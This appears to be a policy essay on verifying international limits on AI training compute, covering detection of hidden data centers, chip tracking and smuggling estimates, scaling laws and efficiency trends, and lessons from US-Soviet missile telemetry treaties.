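A search that finds nearly every hidden site can still be of little use if it also flags many innocent ones. Suppose, for illustration, that a country has 1,000 steady loads of about 10 MW, two of which are hidden AI data centers. A test that detects 95 percent of hidden sites and wrongly flags 1 percent of innocent ones would flag, on average, 1.9 hidden sites and 10 innocent ones. Only about 16 percent of the flagged sites would be hidden data centers, even though the test classifies about 99 percent of the loads correctly.

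The verifier can improve these odds with a second source of evidence. If the second source makes its mistakes independently of the first, the calculation is:

odds after the second alarm = odds after the first alarm × detection rate ÷ false-alarm rate

After the first alarm, the odds are 1.9 to 10, or 0.19. A second test as good as the first multiplies them by 95, to about 18 to 1. Even a much weaker test helps a good deal:

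| Second source | Hidden sites flagged by both | Innocent sites flagged by both | Chance that a flagged site is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9 | 10 | 16 percent |
| Independent, 80 percent detection, 10 percent false alarms | 1.5 | 1.0 | 60 percent |
| Independent, 95 percent detection, 1 percent false alarms | 1.8 | 0.1 | 95 percent |
| 95 percent detection, but fooled by half of the same innocent sites | 1.8 | 5.0 | 27 percent |

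The last row is probably closest to what a verifier would get by combining satellite pictures with electricity records. Koopmanschap and Barten treat the two as independent, and they are right that a site disguised against one might still show up in the other. But a large bitcoin mine has both a steady load and conspicuous cooling, so both methods could mistake it for an AI data center. Evidence that doesn't depend on the size of the load, such as a record of who bought the chips or a report from an employee, would help more.

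Requiring two sources to agree also means missing more real sites. If two independent tests each detect 95 percent of hidden sites, counting only the sites that both detect lowers the detection rate to 90 percent, or to 76 percent with the weaker second source.

If the sites were smaller, a much larger share of the alarms would be false. If the rival divided the same 20 MW among 20 sites of 1 MW, and the country had 30,000 loads of that size, the first test would flag 19 hidden sites and 300 innocent ones. Only 6 percent of its alarms would be real. The share would probably be even lower in practice, because a false-alarm rate of 1 percent is optimistic when a hidden site's chillers look like a hospital's.

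### What a hidden site could train

How much a missed site matters depends on the compute threshold. Koopmanschap and Barten compared four proposed agreements that would ban training above a fixed total. A 2025 proposal by Scher and colleagues sets the limit at 10²⁴ FLOP, and one by Al Ramiah and colleagues sets it at 10²⁵. Two others, *A Narrow Path* and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, set it at 10²⁷. The table gives the time that sites of different sizes would take to reach each total, if they ran at 35 percent of their 8-bit peak:

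| Site | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 H100-equivalents | 5.5 months | 4.6 years | 46 years | 460 years |
| 1,000 H100-equivalents | 17 days | 5.5 months | 4.6 years | 46 years |
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | 1.7 days | 17 days | 5.5 months | 4.6 years |
| 100,000 H100-equivalents | 4 hours | 1.7 days | 17 days | 5.5 months |

If the limit were 10²⁷ FLOP, a verifier could miss a single site of 10,000 H100-equivalents without much risk, since the site would take four and a half years to reach the limit and few developers would wait that long for one model. A more worrying site would have closer to 100,000, which is hard to hide. If the limit were 10²⁴ FLOP, the chips in one shipping container could break the agreement in under six months, and looking for buildings would be almost hopeless. Scher and colleagues' proposal would therefore start monitoring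 at just 16 H100s.

The two proposals with the highest totals also limit how fast a cluster may compute. *A Narrow Path* would forbid clusters above 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, about the peak 8-bit speed of 5,000 H100s. Aguirre's limit is ten times higher. A verifier relying on satellites would have a fair chance of enforcing Aguirre's limit on undisguised sites, but could easily miss a cluster just over the limit in *A Narrow Path*. Any of these limits may also have to fall as developers learn to get the same abilities from less computation.

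### One run in many buildings

The table assumes that the whole run happens at one site, which developers normally prefer. *Agora* (2026), which describes a system for training over the internet, notes that ordinary large-scale training depends on fast connections, identical chips and a stable pool of hardware.

Distributed training loosens these requirements. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps, then sends the others the total change in its parameters. The sites average these changes and resume training from the same updated parameters. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), researchers have let sites train separately for up to 500 steps with only a small loss in quality.

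The largest run of this kind as of March 2026 produced a model with 72 billion parameters. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, explain how volunteers trained it over ordinary internet connections. Each participant needed only eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, which fit in a single server, and exchanged results once every 30 steps. In each block of 4,096 parameters, the participant sent only the 64 largest changes, using 2 bits for the size of each change and 12 for its position:

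64 × (2 + 12) = 896 bits, instead of 4,096 × 32 = 131,072 bits

This is a 146-fold reduction. Each exchange for the whole model came to about 2 gigabytes, roughly the size of a downloaded film. A data center ordinarily sends and receives far more than that, so internet traffic would be weak evidence that a site had joined such a run.

The volunteers trained the model on 1.1 trillion tokens, which works out to about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. It answered 67.1 percent of questions correctly on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, compared with 65.6 percent for Llama 2 70B. Meta had trained Llama 2 70B in a conventional data center on nearly twice as much text. The comparison is loose because Meta's model dates from 2023 and used different data. Still, it suggests that training over the internet doesn't necessarily ruin a model.

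The main drawback of splitting a training run across small sites is the extra computation. Epoch AI reports that going from one site to eight is equivalent to losing a factor of 1.5 in training compute. If every further eightfold increase adds another factor of 1.5, a run would need about 1.6 times as much computation across ten sites as at one, and about six times as much across 10,000. Ten sites with 1,000 H100-equivalents each would need about 260 days to match a centralized run of 10²⁶ FLOP, instead of 167 days at one site with the same total capacity. Each of the ten sites would draw about 1 MW, well below the size at which Clymer's program worked. A power meter would also be less useful, because the chips at each site would synchronize mainly with each other and the swings in power would be small.

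Reinforcement learning is even easier to spread out, because the machines that generate answers can use a slightly outdated copy of the model. The company Prime Intellect coordinated more than 800 machines or groups of machines this way to train INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion parameters.

Training runs distributed over the internet are still far smaller than frontier runs. Covenant-72B used about half the computation that the strictest of the four proposals would allow, and about a thousandth of what Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4, xAI's leading model of 2025. In December 2025, Epoch AI found that the computation used in distributed runs was growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier training. If both trends held, distributed runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that they will catch up this decade.

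Epoch AI thinks frontier-scale training over the internet is technically feasible but doubts whether small companies and volunteers can gather enough chips. That doubt applies less to governments, which could assign chips they already own. Scher and Thiergart warn that several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could carry out a large run together, and that an agreement might therefore have to cover fairly small data centers. However, nobody has publicly demonstrated a frontier run on sites that small, and a government trying it for the first time in secret would have to solve the engineering problems without much outside help.

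### Counting chips instead of buildings

Because small and scattered sites are so hard to find, Scher and Thiergart would rather track the chips than hope to discover secret data centers. Only a few companies make advanced AI chips, so an analyst can estimate how many exist and subtract those with a known owner:

unaccounted chips = chips sold − chips traced to an owner

The remainder is a rough upper limit on what a rival could have hidden. It doesn't depend on how well anyone disguises a building.

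Most of the world's AI computing capacity is easy to attribute. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of it at the end of 2025. In the data that Koopmanschap and Barten used, 4.5 million of 20.2 million chips were not attributed to a specific company. (They call the units chips, but the total matches Epoch AI's count in H100-equivalents.) About 1.1 million of the unattributed chips had gone to Chinese buyers, counted as a group, and the other 3.4 million to a mixture of smaller and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these, leaving on the order of a million.

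Unidentified chip owners are usually not secret. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says the "Other" category probably consists mostly of smaller cloud companies, including CoreWeave, which openly rents out chips in data centers with 850 MW of capacity. But even a limit of one million H100-equivalents on hidden computing would be very loose, because that many could do 10²⁷ FLOP in 17 days.

The bookkeeping errors are also much larger than the sites a verifier would be looking for. In April 2026 Epoch AI discovered that it had been counting some of Oracle's chips twice (*Changelog*, 2026). The correction removed about 1 million H100-equivalents from the total, enough for 100 sites with 10,000 each. Delays between sale and installation make the count less certain still. Epoch AI estimates that buyers had acquired about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 but had only about 16 million running, so about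 4 million were in transit, in storage or waiting for a building.

Rapid growth makes the problem worse. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. At that pace, the world's total would have nearly doubled between the end of 2025 and September 2026, and a 5 percent error in that total would have grown to about 2 million H100-equivalents.

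Smuggling shows how many chips can get past a government that is trying to control them. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, in violation of American export controls, with a 90 percent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Indictments and press reports describe nearly 300,000 diverted or missing. The interval is wide mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling becomes public, and Epoch AI allowed for anything from 10 to 80 percent.

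Trade statistics offer a partial check. Juniewicz points out in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI estimates that the $2.5 billion of servers in the largest smuggling indictment held about 141,000 H100-equivalents. At that price, the missing $3.2 billion would have bought about 180,000. The mismatch is good evidence that a large amount of trade went unrecorded, but it doesn't prove that the servers contained banned chips or show where they went.

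Ownership records also don't show who is using a chip. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has access to 2.8 million H100-equivalents (90 percent range: 1.8 to 4.8 million), including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing capacity. The rented chips are in other countries under other companies' names, so a search of Chinese territory would miss them no matter how small a building it could detect.

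## Does the scale of a training run reveal what the model can do?

A verifier who located every chip and counted every FLOP would know how much computation went into a rival's model, but not how good the model was. Missile telemetry came from the weapon itself during a test, so analysts could see how hard it accelerated and when its engines stopped. Power and heat come from the process that makes the model. A rocket factory's electricity use wouldn't reveal the range of its rockets, but a model's quality does depend on training compute in a fairly regular way.

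### From compute to prediction error

Researchers measure how well a language model predicts text by its loss. A model with a loss of L typically gives the correct next token a probability of e⁻ᴸ, so a lower loss means better predictions. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind fitted a formula to the results of more than 400 training runs. It is usually called the Chinchilla scaling law, after the model they built with it. If the developer divides the compute sensibly between a larger model and more text, the formula reduces to roughly

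loss = 1.69 + 0.109 × (10²⁶ ÷ C)^0.154

where C is the training compute in FLOP. The 1.69 is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, because nobody can predict text perfectly. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP has a predicted loss of 1.845, and one of 10²⁶ has 1.799. Ten times as much computation therefore removes about 30 percent of the avoidable loss and raises the typical probability of the correct token from 15.8 to 16.5 percent.

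A verifier, though, wants to know whether a model can break into a computer network or design a weapon, and no one can infer that from a loss of 1.799. The constants were also fitted to models trained with the text and methods that DeepMind used in 2022.

### Why proposals limit compute anyway

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) explains why a government that feared a dangerous model would want to stop the training run. A frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Once the model exists, its owner can't prove to a rival that every copy is gone, because the parameters of the leading open models fit in about a terabyte, the capacity of an ordinary laptop drive. The government therefore has to act before there is a finished model to test, when compute is one of the few things it can measure.

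Barnett adds that a compute threshold works only if advanced models require large, monitored clusters and anything a developer can train below the threshold is harmless. Better training methods undermine both conditions.

### The same ability for less compute

OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, and gpt-oss-20b, a small model the company released in 2025, took about the same amount of computation to train. The newer model does much better on the MMLU exam, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. An analyst with a perfect FLOP count for both would have rated them equal. Researchers allow for such improvements by calculating "effective compute":

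effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain

The efficiency gain is how many times more computation older methods would need to produce an equally good model. Nobody knows it well, and the published estimates that Epoch AI collected range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year.

Scher (2025), in *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, tracked the least training compute any model had used to reach each score on a combined index of ten benchmarks. That minimum fell by a median of 16-fold a year and a weighted average of 57-fold, but the rates for individual scores ranged from twofold to nearly 30,000-fold. A critic objected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, had made later models' gains look larger than they were. Scher repeated the analysis without them and got 16-fold and 44-fold, and the critic withdrew the objection. The critic still thought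 the method overstated progress, partly because developers increasingly tune their models to do well on benchmarks. But the critic also forecast that the compute needed for one level of ability would fall 13-fold over the following year.

At the low end, Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* estimates 1.6-fold a year with the data and model size held fixed. This doesn't necessarily contradict the higher figures. Epoch AI thinks much of the improvement comes from better training data, which Gundlach's figure leaves out.

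The last column below shows what each estimate implies for an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today:

| Source | Annual fall in compute needed | What it covers | Compute needed after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6-fold | Fixed data and model size | 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Scher and Thiergart, from an earlier study | 3-fold | Pretraining, 2012 to 2023 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Epoch AI | 10-fold (80 percent interval: 2 to 50) | All training | 10²⁴ FLOP |
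| Scher's overall judgment | 20-fold (80 percent interval: 2 to 200) | Catching up with an ability that already exists | 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP |

If Epoch AI's best guess is right, an ability that now takes a large data center would in two years take only the chips in one shipping container. But Epoch AI's interval of 2 to 50 becomes a 625-fold range after two years, compared with a roughly 18-fold range for the computation in a hypothetical run at Horinger. Measuring power more accurately would not narrow the 625-fold range.

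*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives more support to compute thresholds. It compares the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older design it replaced. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Two changes whose advantage grows with the size of the run account for 88 percent of the estimated efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023. If most progress works this way, a small secret project would gain much less from new methods than a large one would. But the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the estimates extend the trend to runs 100,000 times larger.

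### Compute spent somewhere else

Developers can also train a model on the answers of a better one, which is called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI cites, kept 97 percent of the original model's performance with 3 percent of its training compute. Most of the computation behind such a model went into training the better one, which may belong to another company in another country. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the US science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic's models. If he is right, some of the electricity behind a leading Chinese model was used in the United States.

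Reinforcement learning after pretraining can greatly improve a model, and its power use can look like that of serving customers. Epoch AI says developers publish too little about this stage to establish a reliable trend.

A finished model can also do better if it uses more computation on each answer. On the index that Scher used, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 41 when it answered immediately and 50 when it reasoned first, with the same parameters. A verifier who had measured its training perfectly would still have needed to know how its owner planned to run it. Barnett points out that if a model becomes dangerous only with a great deal of computation per answer, its owner may need a big cluster that inspectors already watch.

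### The price of using a model

The price of using AI is also falling quickly, a trend easily confused with the fall in training compute. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

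These are prices of answers, and they depend on competition and chip costs as well as better methods. Roodman and Bye find that the price falls 75-fold a year when an ability is new but only 4.7-fold a year two years later, perhaps because the first company to offer it can briefly charge a premium. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the overall fall at 5- to 10-fold a year. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, that study attributes only about threefold a year to better algorithms, after excluding the effects of competition and cheaper hardware.

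The cost of training a model and the cost of running it can even move in opposite directions. A developer who trains a small model on far more text than usual spends more on training to make each answer cheaper. A verifier who used Roodman and Bye's figure to lower a training threshold 13-fold every year would be relying on the wrong measure, even if the right rate happened to be similar.

### What China's models show

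Huawei's Horinger campus, which Cottier and Bye measured mainly from its cooling equipment, has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. Yet Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of only seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind (CAISI, 2026). In late November, Ahmed (2026) gave a possible lag of up to nine months in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, citing export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

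Other measures make the gap look smaller. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026) cites a 2.7 percent difference in performance from Stanford's AI Index, but that doesn't convert into months. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by only four months on average since January 2026. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* argues that this gap moves in cycles, widening when a leading company makes an advance and narrowing as others copy it, so any figure depends on when someone measures it.

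How can a site with a fourteenth of the capacity go with a lag of only seven or eight months? Part of the answer is that everything grows so fast. According to Epoch AI, the compute used to train frontier language models has increased fivefold a year since 2020. If both countries' compute grows at that rate and both use equally good methods, the lag in years is:

lag = log(ratio of compute) ÷ log(5 × annual efficiency gain)

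A 14-fold compute disadvantage would mean a lag of about 20 months with no efficiency gain, 12 months with a threefold gain, and eight months with Epoch AI's tenfold gain. A very large gap in compute can therefore produce only a short lag, so the Chinese results are compatible with compute mattering a great deal.

The close match with the measured lag is partly luck, because the 14-fold ratio compares two sites. Horinger had taken only about 11 percent of Huawei's newer chips, and Chinese companies also rent hundreds of thousands of chips from Western cloud companies, as Everlyn and colleagues note. For whole countries, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72 percent of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. That sevenfold ratio would give a lag of about six months with a tenfold efficiency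 gain and 15 months with none.

The race would have looked much closer if judged by electrical capacity. Everlyn and colleagues count 56 GW of data centers in the United States, only 2.3 times their total for China, but both figures include data centers of every kind.

A training run also may not use a whole site. Cottier and Bye think Horinger probably serves many users, and a Chinese company could have trained its best model on a small part of some other campus. Comparing spending by individual companies works somewhat better. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. But compute spending also covers experiments and serving customers.

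Computing capacity does at least indicate which country is ahead. The United States has most of it, and every model at the frontier of Epoch AI's index since 2023 has been American. Capacity is a much poorer guide to the size of the American lead, which someone who knew only Horinger's capacity could not have predicted.

### Testing the model itself

The simplest way to find out what a model can do is to use it. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 on its own rented or owned chips, much as if American engineers had been able to fire a Soviet missile themselves. It used nine benchmarks in five fields, including two that were not public, and converted the results into a single measure of ability with a method from educational testing:

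chance of solving a task = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50 percent chance of solving it. The method estimates the ability of every model and the difficulty of every task together, from the full table of results. CAISI then rescales ability so that each additional 200 points triples the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. If DeepSeek V4 had a 50 percent chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would have about a 93 percent chance.

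Technical papers are useful but less trustworthy. If a developer publishes the number of parameters and training tokens, an analyst can calculate the training compute without looking at a data center. But the developer also chooses which test results to publish. DeepSeek's own results suggested that V4 was about two months behind the American frontier, while CAISI's tests put it eight months behind. On a private test of translating software from one programming language to another, V4 scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent.

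A model's rank also depends on the task. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a comparison of front-end coding, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that, given 41 known flaws in the software that runs Chrome's web pages, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the program, while the best American models did so for an average of 20. No estimate of Kimi K3's total training compute could have shown that it would rank so differently on the two tasks.

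The two institutes worked quickly, but they could start only because Moonshot had made the model available. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also uses public models for its November evaluations. Testing a public version can still underestimate what the developer has. The institutes tested the American models with safeguards off to measure their full hacking ability, while ordinary customers get them with safeguards on.

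To learn what an unreleased model can do, an outsider would probably need an inside source. An employee could pass on internal test results, as Oleg Penkovsky passed on material about Soviet missiles. Barnett thinks a government might struggle to recruit leading researchers secretly, because so few people can advance the state of the art. But their disappearance would reveal only that a program existed, and not how well its model worked.

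Companies do hold back models stronger than the ones they sell. In July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, and said it did not plan to release anything with that level of mathematical ability for several months. Outsiders knew about the model because OpenAI chose to tell them. A government lab could keep such a model secret, leaving foreign analysts with no model to test and no paper to read. At best, they would have a power trace that looked like the trace from any other large run.

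## What can an agreement supply that interception cannot?

In the 1950s, American stations had to intercept whatever Soviet telemetry they could from across the border. From the mid-1990s, a treaty obliged Russia to send the United States tapes of telemetry from its missile tests, along with instructions for reading them. An agreement on AI could similarly give a verifier the operator's account of its work and access to the machines that did it.

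### From concealment to exchange

The 1972 agreement, reproduced in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *SALT I Text*, bans deliberate concealment without specifying which practices count, and the two governments later disagreed over whether encrypting telemetry did. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* argued that such gaps were deliberate, because the Soviet Union was developing weapons that clearer terms might have restricted.

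The second agreement, SALT II, signed on June 18, 1979, let each side transmit telemetry however it liked, even in code, except "whenever such denial impedes verification" (American Presidency Project, *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, 1979). But the treaty never specified which data verification required. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* points out that this left the decision to the country testing the missile. The other country would also have had trouble proving that a channel it couldn't read was needed for verification. SALT II never entered into force, and in the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of encrypting more than the treaty allowed.

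SALT II also made telemetry more important, because it limited changes to missiles as well as their numbers. A missile counted as a new type if, for example, its throw-weight differed from an existing missile's by more than 5 percent. Throw-weight is the combined weight of the warheads, the device that releases them and any decoys. For the six-tonne payload in the earlier example, 5 percent is 0.3 tonnes, but a five-second mistake in extending the acceleration curve changed the estimate by 0.7 tonnes. An analyst relying on intercepts could easily have missed a violation or reported one that hadn't happened.

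The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, or START, went much further. The two presidents signed it on July 31, 1991, which Bernard mistakenly gives as the date of its implementation. It came into force in December 1994 and expired 15 years later. According to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *START I Treaty*, Article X required a country testing a long-range missile to broadcast all the measurements made on board. It could not encrypt or jam the signal, send it in a narrow beam, or store the data in a capsule for later recovery. The ban on capsules covered the recoverable tapes that Soviet engineers were reportedly developing in 1979.

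The testing country still chose what to measure. But under the State Department's *Protocol on Telemetric Information*, as later revised, it had 65 days to hand over:

- tapes of everything the missile had broadcast
- a description of the signal's format
- the names and conversion factors of the measurements that showed acceleration, the separation of stages and the release of warheads
- a calculated record of the missile's acceleration, with at least five values a second, accurate to better than 0.1 meters per second squared where possible

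Each country also had to demonstrate its playback equipment and offer to sell it. If a tape was incomplete or unreadable, the recipient could complain, and the sender had 45 days to explain the problem or supply a new copy.

Much of Brandwein's article is about identifying and calibrating Soviet instruments. Now the engineers who had built the missile would do that work for the most important measurements. With acceleration known this accurately, an analyst who also knew the weights of the propellant and the empty stage could estimate the six-tonne payload with an error of no more than about 0.1 tonnes, well within SALT II's 5 percent.

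The Congressional Research Service distinguishes between information that an intelligence service would like and the narrower information needed to check a treaty's limits. START's telemetry rules gave the Americans mainly the second kind. Each side could still encrypt or store some data on a total of up to 11 flight tests a year, though never data on the working of the missile's stages. The required conversion factors would not have directly settled the old dispute about the SS-19's accuracy.

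### Why the exchange shrank

New START, which replaced the 1991 treaty, came into force on February 5, 2011. During the negotiations, Russia strongly resisted another full exchange of telemetry. It was developing new missiles while the United States only occasionally tested old ones, so Russia would have revealed much more than it learned. The two sides agreed to exchange data from an equal number of launches, up to five a year.

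According to the Defense Department's copy of the telemetry annex, a country could use any method to deny access to launch telemetry it did not offer to share. The annex also dropped START's requirement to provide conversion factors and an acceleration record, so even an analyst with a telemetry tape would have had to repeat some of Brandwein's calibration.

The governments exchanged less telemetry than New START allowed. They agreed to share data from one launch each for 2012, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Land and Sea Exchange*. The Daily Signal complained that Russia would probably choose tests of its aging missiles, leaving the United States unable to read the telemetry from new ones. That was a reasonable complaint about intelligence but a weaker one about verification, because New START did not limit throw-weight and Defense Secretary Robert Gates said the United States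 did not need Russian telemetry to check compliance.

The evidence needed to verify an AI agreement would also depend on what it limited. An agreement that limited only the number of chips at a site would need inspectors to count them, and might not need a power meter. A limit on the total FLOP in a training run would require records of the computation. If the limit applied to what a model could do, someone would have to test the model.

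In February 2021 the United States and Russia extended New START for five years, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Russia suspended its participation on February 21, 2023. It still promised to respect the numerical limits and keep announcing launches, according to SIPRI, a Swedish institute that studies arms control. The United States then stopped providing telemetry too.

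New START expired in February 2026. Lewis and Stein's *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026) mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the governments talked. After six months, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that there was no dialogue. In late September, a Kremlin spokesman was still saying that talks should have started "yesterday", according to DeCamp's *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (2026).

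Data from an agreement can remain useful after the agreement ends. The Congressional Research Service noted that START's records would remain useful for as long as the missiles they described stayed in service, which can be decades. Inspectors' records of AI data centers would go out of date much sooner because the sites grow quickly.

### Accounting for chip-hours

The closest AI counterpart to a telemetry tape would be a declaration in which the operator lists what its chips did and when. Scher and Thiergart call the method for checking such a list "compute accounting". The verifier confirms as much of the declared work as possible, then asks whether the rest of the site's capacity could have supported a forbidden training run:

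unexplained chip-hours = chip-hours available − chip-hours of confirmed work

A site with 81,000 H100-equivalents, the estimate for Huawei's Horinger campus, has 175 million chip-hours available in 90 days. At 35 percent of peak 8-bit speed, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 40 million chip-hours. To rule out such a run, the verifier must confirm how the site used 77 percent of those available chip-hours. For a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, the share rises to 98 percent. If the country has several sites, the verifier must also add up their unexplained chip-hours, because a developer could spread one run across all of them.

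The verifier can check the declaration by rerunning randomly chosen pieces of the work and comparing the results. If a fraction f of the declaration is false and the verifier reruns n pieces of equal size, then:

chance of catching a false piece = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If the operator used 23 percent of its time for a secret run of 10²⁶ FLOP and reported invented work to cover it, 12 reruns would have a 95 percent chance of exposing the deception. For a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, the false share would be only 2.3 percent, and the verifier would need about 130 reruns for the same chance. Either number is manageable if each rerun covers a short piece of work.

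These figures assume that a rerun always exposes false work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* gives several reasons it might not. The same model can give slightly different results when it processes the same input twice, so a mismatch doesn't prove that anyone lied. An operator might also write code or choose data to pass a partial rerun, and the paper lists preventing this as an unsolved problem.

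Reruns also can't show that the chips did nothing else at the same time. The verifier needs a meter that the operator can't tamper with to check that. Kimpson and colleagues estimate that knowing how much energy the declared work should take reduces by about two-thirds the amount of computation that could be hidden. The declaration and the meter are therefore much more useful together than separately.

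An agreement could let inspectors see what the roof hides from satellites. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors visit data centers, count the chips and install security cameras to make sure no one removes any. At Horinger, that would replace an estimate with a nearly fourfold range with a count of known chips. A visit wouldn't show what the chips did before the inspectors came or after they left.

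An AI agreement would need a faster reporting schedule than START's 65 days. A report that arrived 65 days into a 90-day training run might leave little time to stop it. In the 1970s, the United States considered a treaty "adequately verifiable" if it could detect a militarily important violation in time to respond. By that standard, operators would have to report their work every few days or weeks.

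Scher and Thiergart also describe a way to make forbidden training impractical, so that the verifier has less to detect. Inspectors could let chips communicate freely within groups of, say, 128, but allow each group only a slow connection to anything outside. That connection could carry the text that users send and receive, but not the much larger updates that chips exchange in training.

Suppose a group of chips produces 100,000 tokens a second and each token takes four bytes, so sending its answers requires 0.4 megabytes per second. At that speed, one of the compressed two-gigabyte exchanges used to train Covenant-72B would take 83 minutes. A determined operator could exchange updates less often or compress them further, so the bandwidth limit would have to tighten as distributed training improved.

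### Following the chips

START included a system for tracking missiles that resembles the one Scher and Thiergart want for chips. Some Soviet missiles traveled on trucks or trains, which made them hard to count by satellite. American analysts had estimated production by watching the factories from above, but they couldn't watch all the time or always tell which vehicles held a missile. START put inspectors at the factory gates to count the missiles as they came out. Each missile had a serial number, the owner reported its movements, and inspectors could check the number on short-notice visits.

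Scher and Thiergart would track chips from the factory or from an inventory of existing chips, so that the verifier wouldn't have to search for hidden buildings. But there are far more chips to track than there were missiles. In the years before New START, Russia was adding six or seven missiles a year to its force. By the end of 2025, the world's AI buyers had acquired the equivalent of about 20 million H100s.

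Sampling would help here too. If 1 percent of the chips on a site's list were missing, checking about 300 of the listed chips at random would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing. But sampling can't find chips that were never on the list, such as those that smugglers moved before the registry began.

Chips might also report their own locations. A server sends a chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key that no other chip has. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so:

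greatest possible distance = 300 kilometers × reply time in milliseconds ÷ 2

A reply within two milliseconds means the chip is no more than 300 kilometers from the server. Servers in several places can narrow down its position. But if the owner extracts the chip's key, a different machine can answer while the real chip runs somewhere else. Critics of New START had a similar worry about missiles. Russia supplied the list of serial numbers, so Americans could not be sure that each number belonged to only one missile.

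### How much to rely on cooperation

Wasil and colleagues describe ten verification methods, five of which a state could use without a rival's permission: satellites and other remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs records and financial intelligence. These methods are attractive because a state can use them before it has an agreement and keep using them if the agreement collapses.

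Each detection method has a countermeasure. Wasil and colleagues suggest that a state could put a data center inside a power plant, where its electricity use would attract less notice, or pump its heat into a large body of water. It could buy chips through shell companies, make its own, or rely on older ones. It could also keep the project small and prevent its employees from contacting outsiders.

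In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues think that such methods can reveal the broad outline of a country's AI program, including its investments in chips and power, but they don't think outsiders can reliably learn the details of its computations.

Some strategists prefer deterrence to an agreement. A government might threaten to sabotage or attack a rival's data centers if the rival went ahead with a dangerous training run. But it would have to know where those data centers were, and it would struggle to use the threat well unless it could also tell when the run was happening. A false alarm could be worse here than under an agreement, since it might lead to an attack on a site that was only answering customers' questions. Cooperative measures could therefore be valuable even to governments that expected to rely mainly on deterrence.

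*Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes six largely independent layers of verification:

1. Security features built into the chips
2. Network taps, which intercept the data that chips send each other
3. Sensors for power and other physical signals, combined with reruns of declared work
4. Programs that encourage and protect whistleblowers
5. Interviews with employees
6. Each country's own intelligence work

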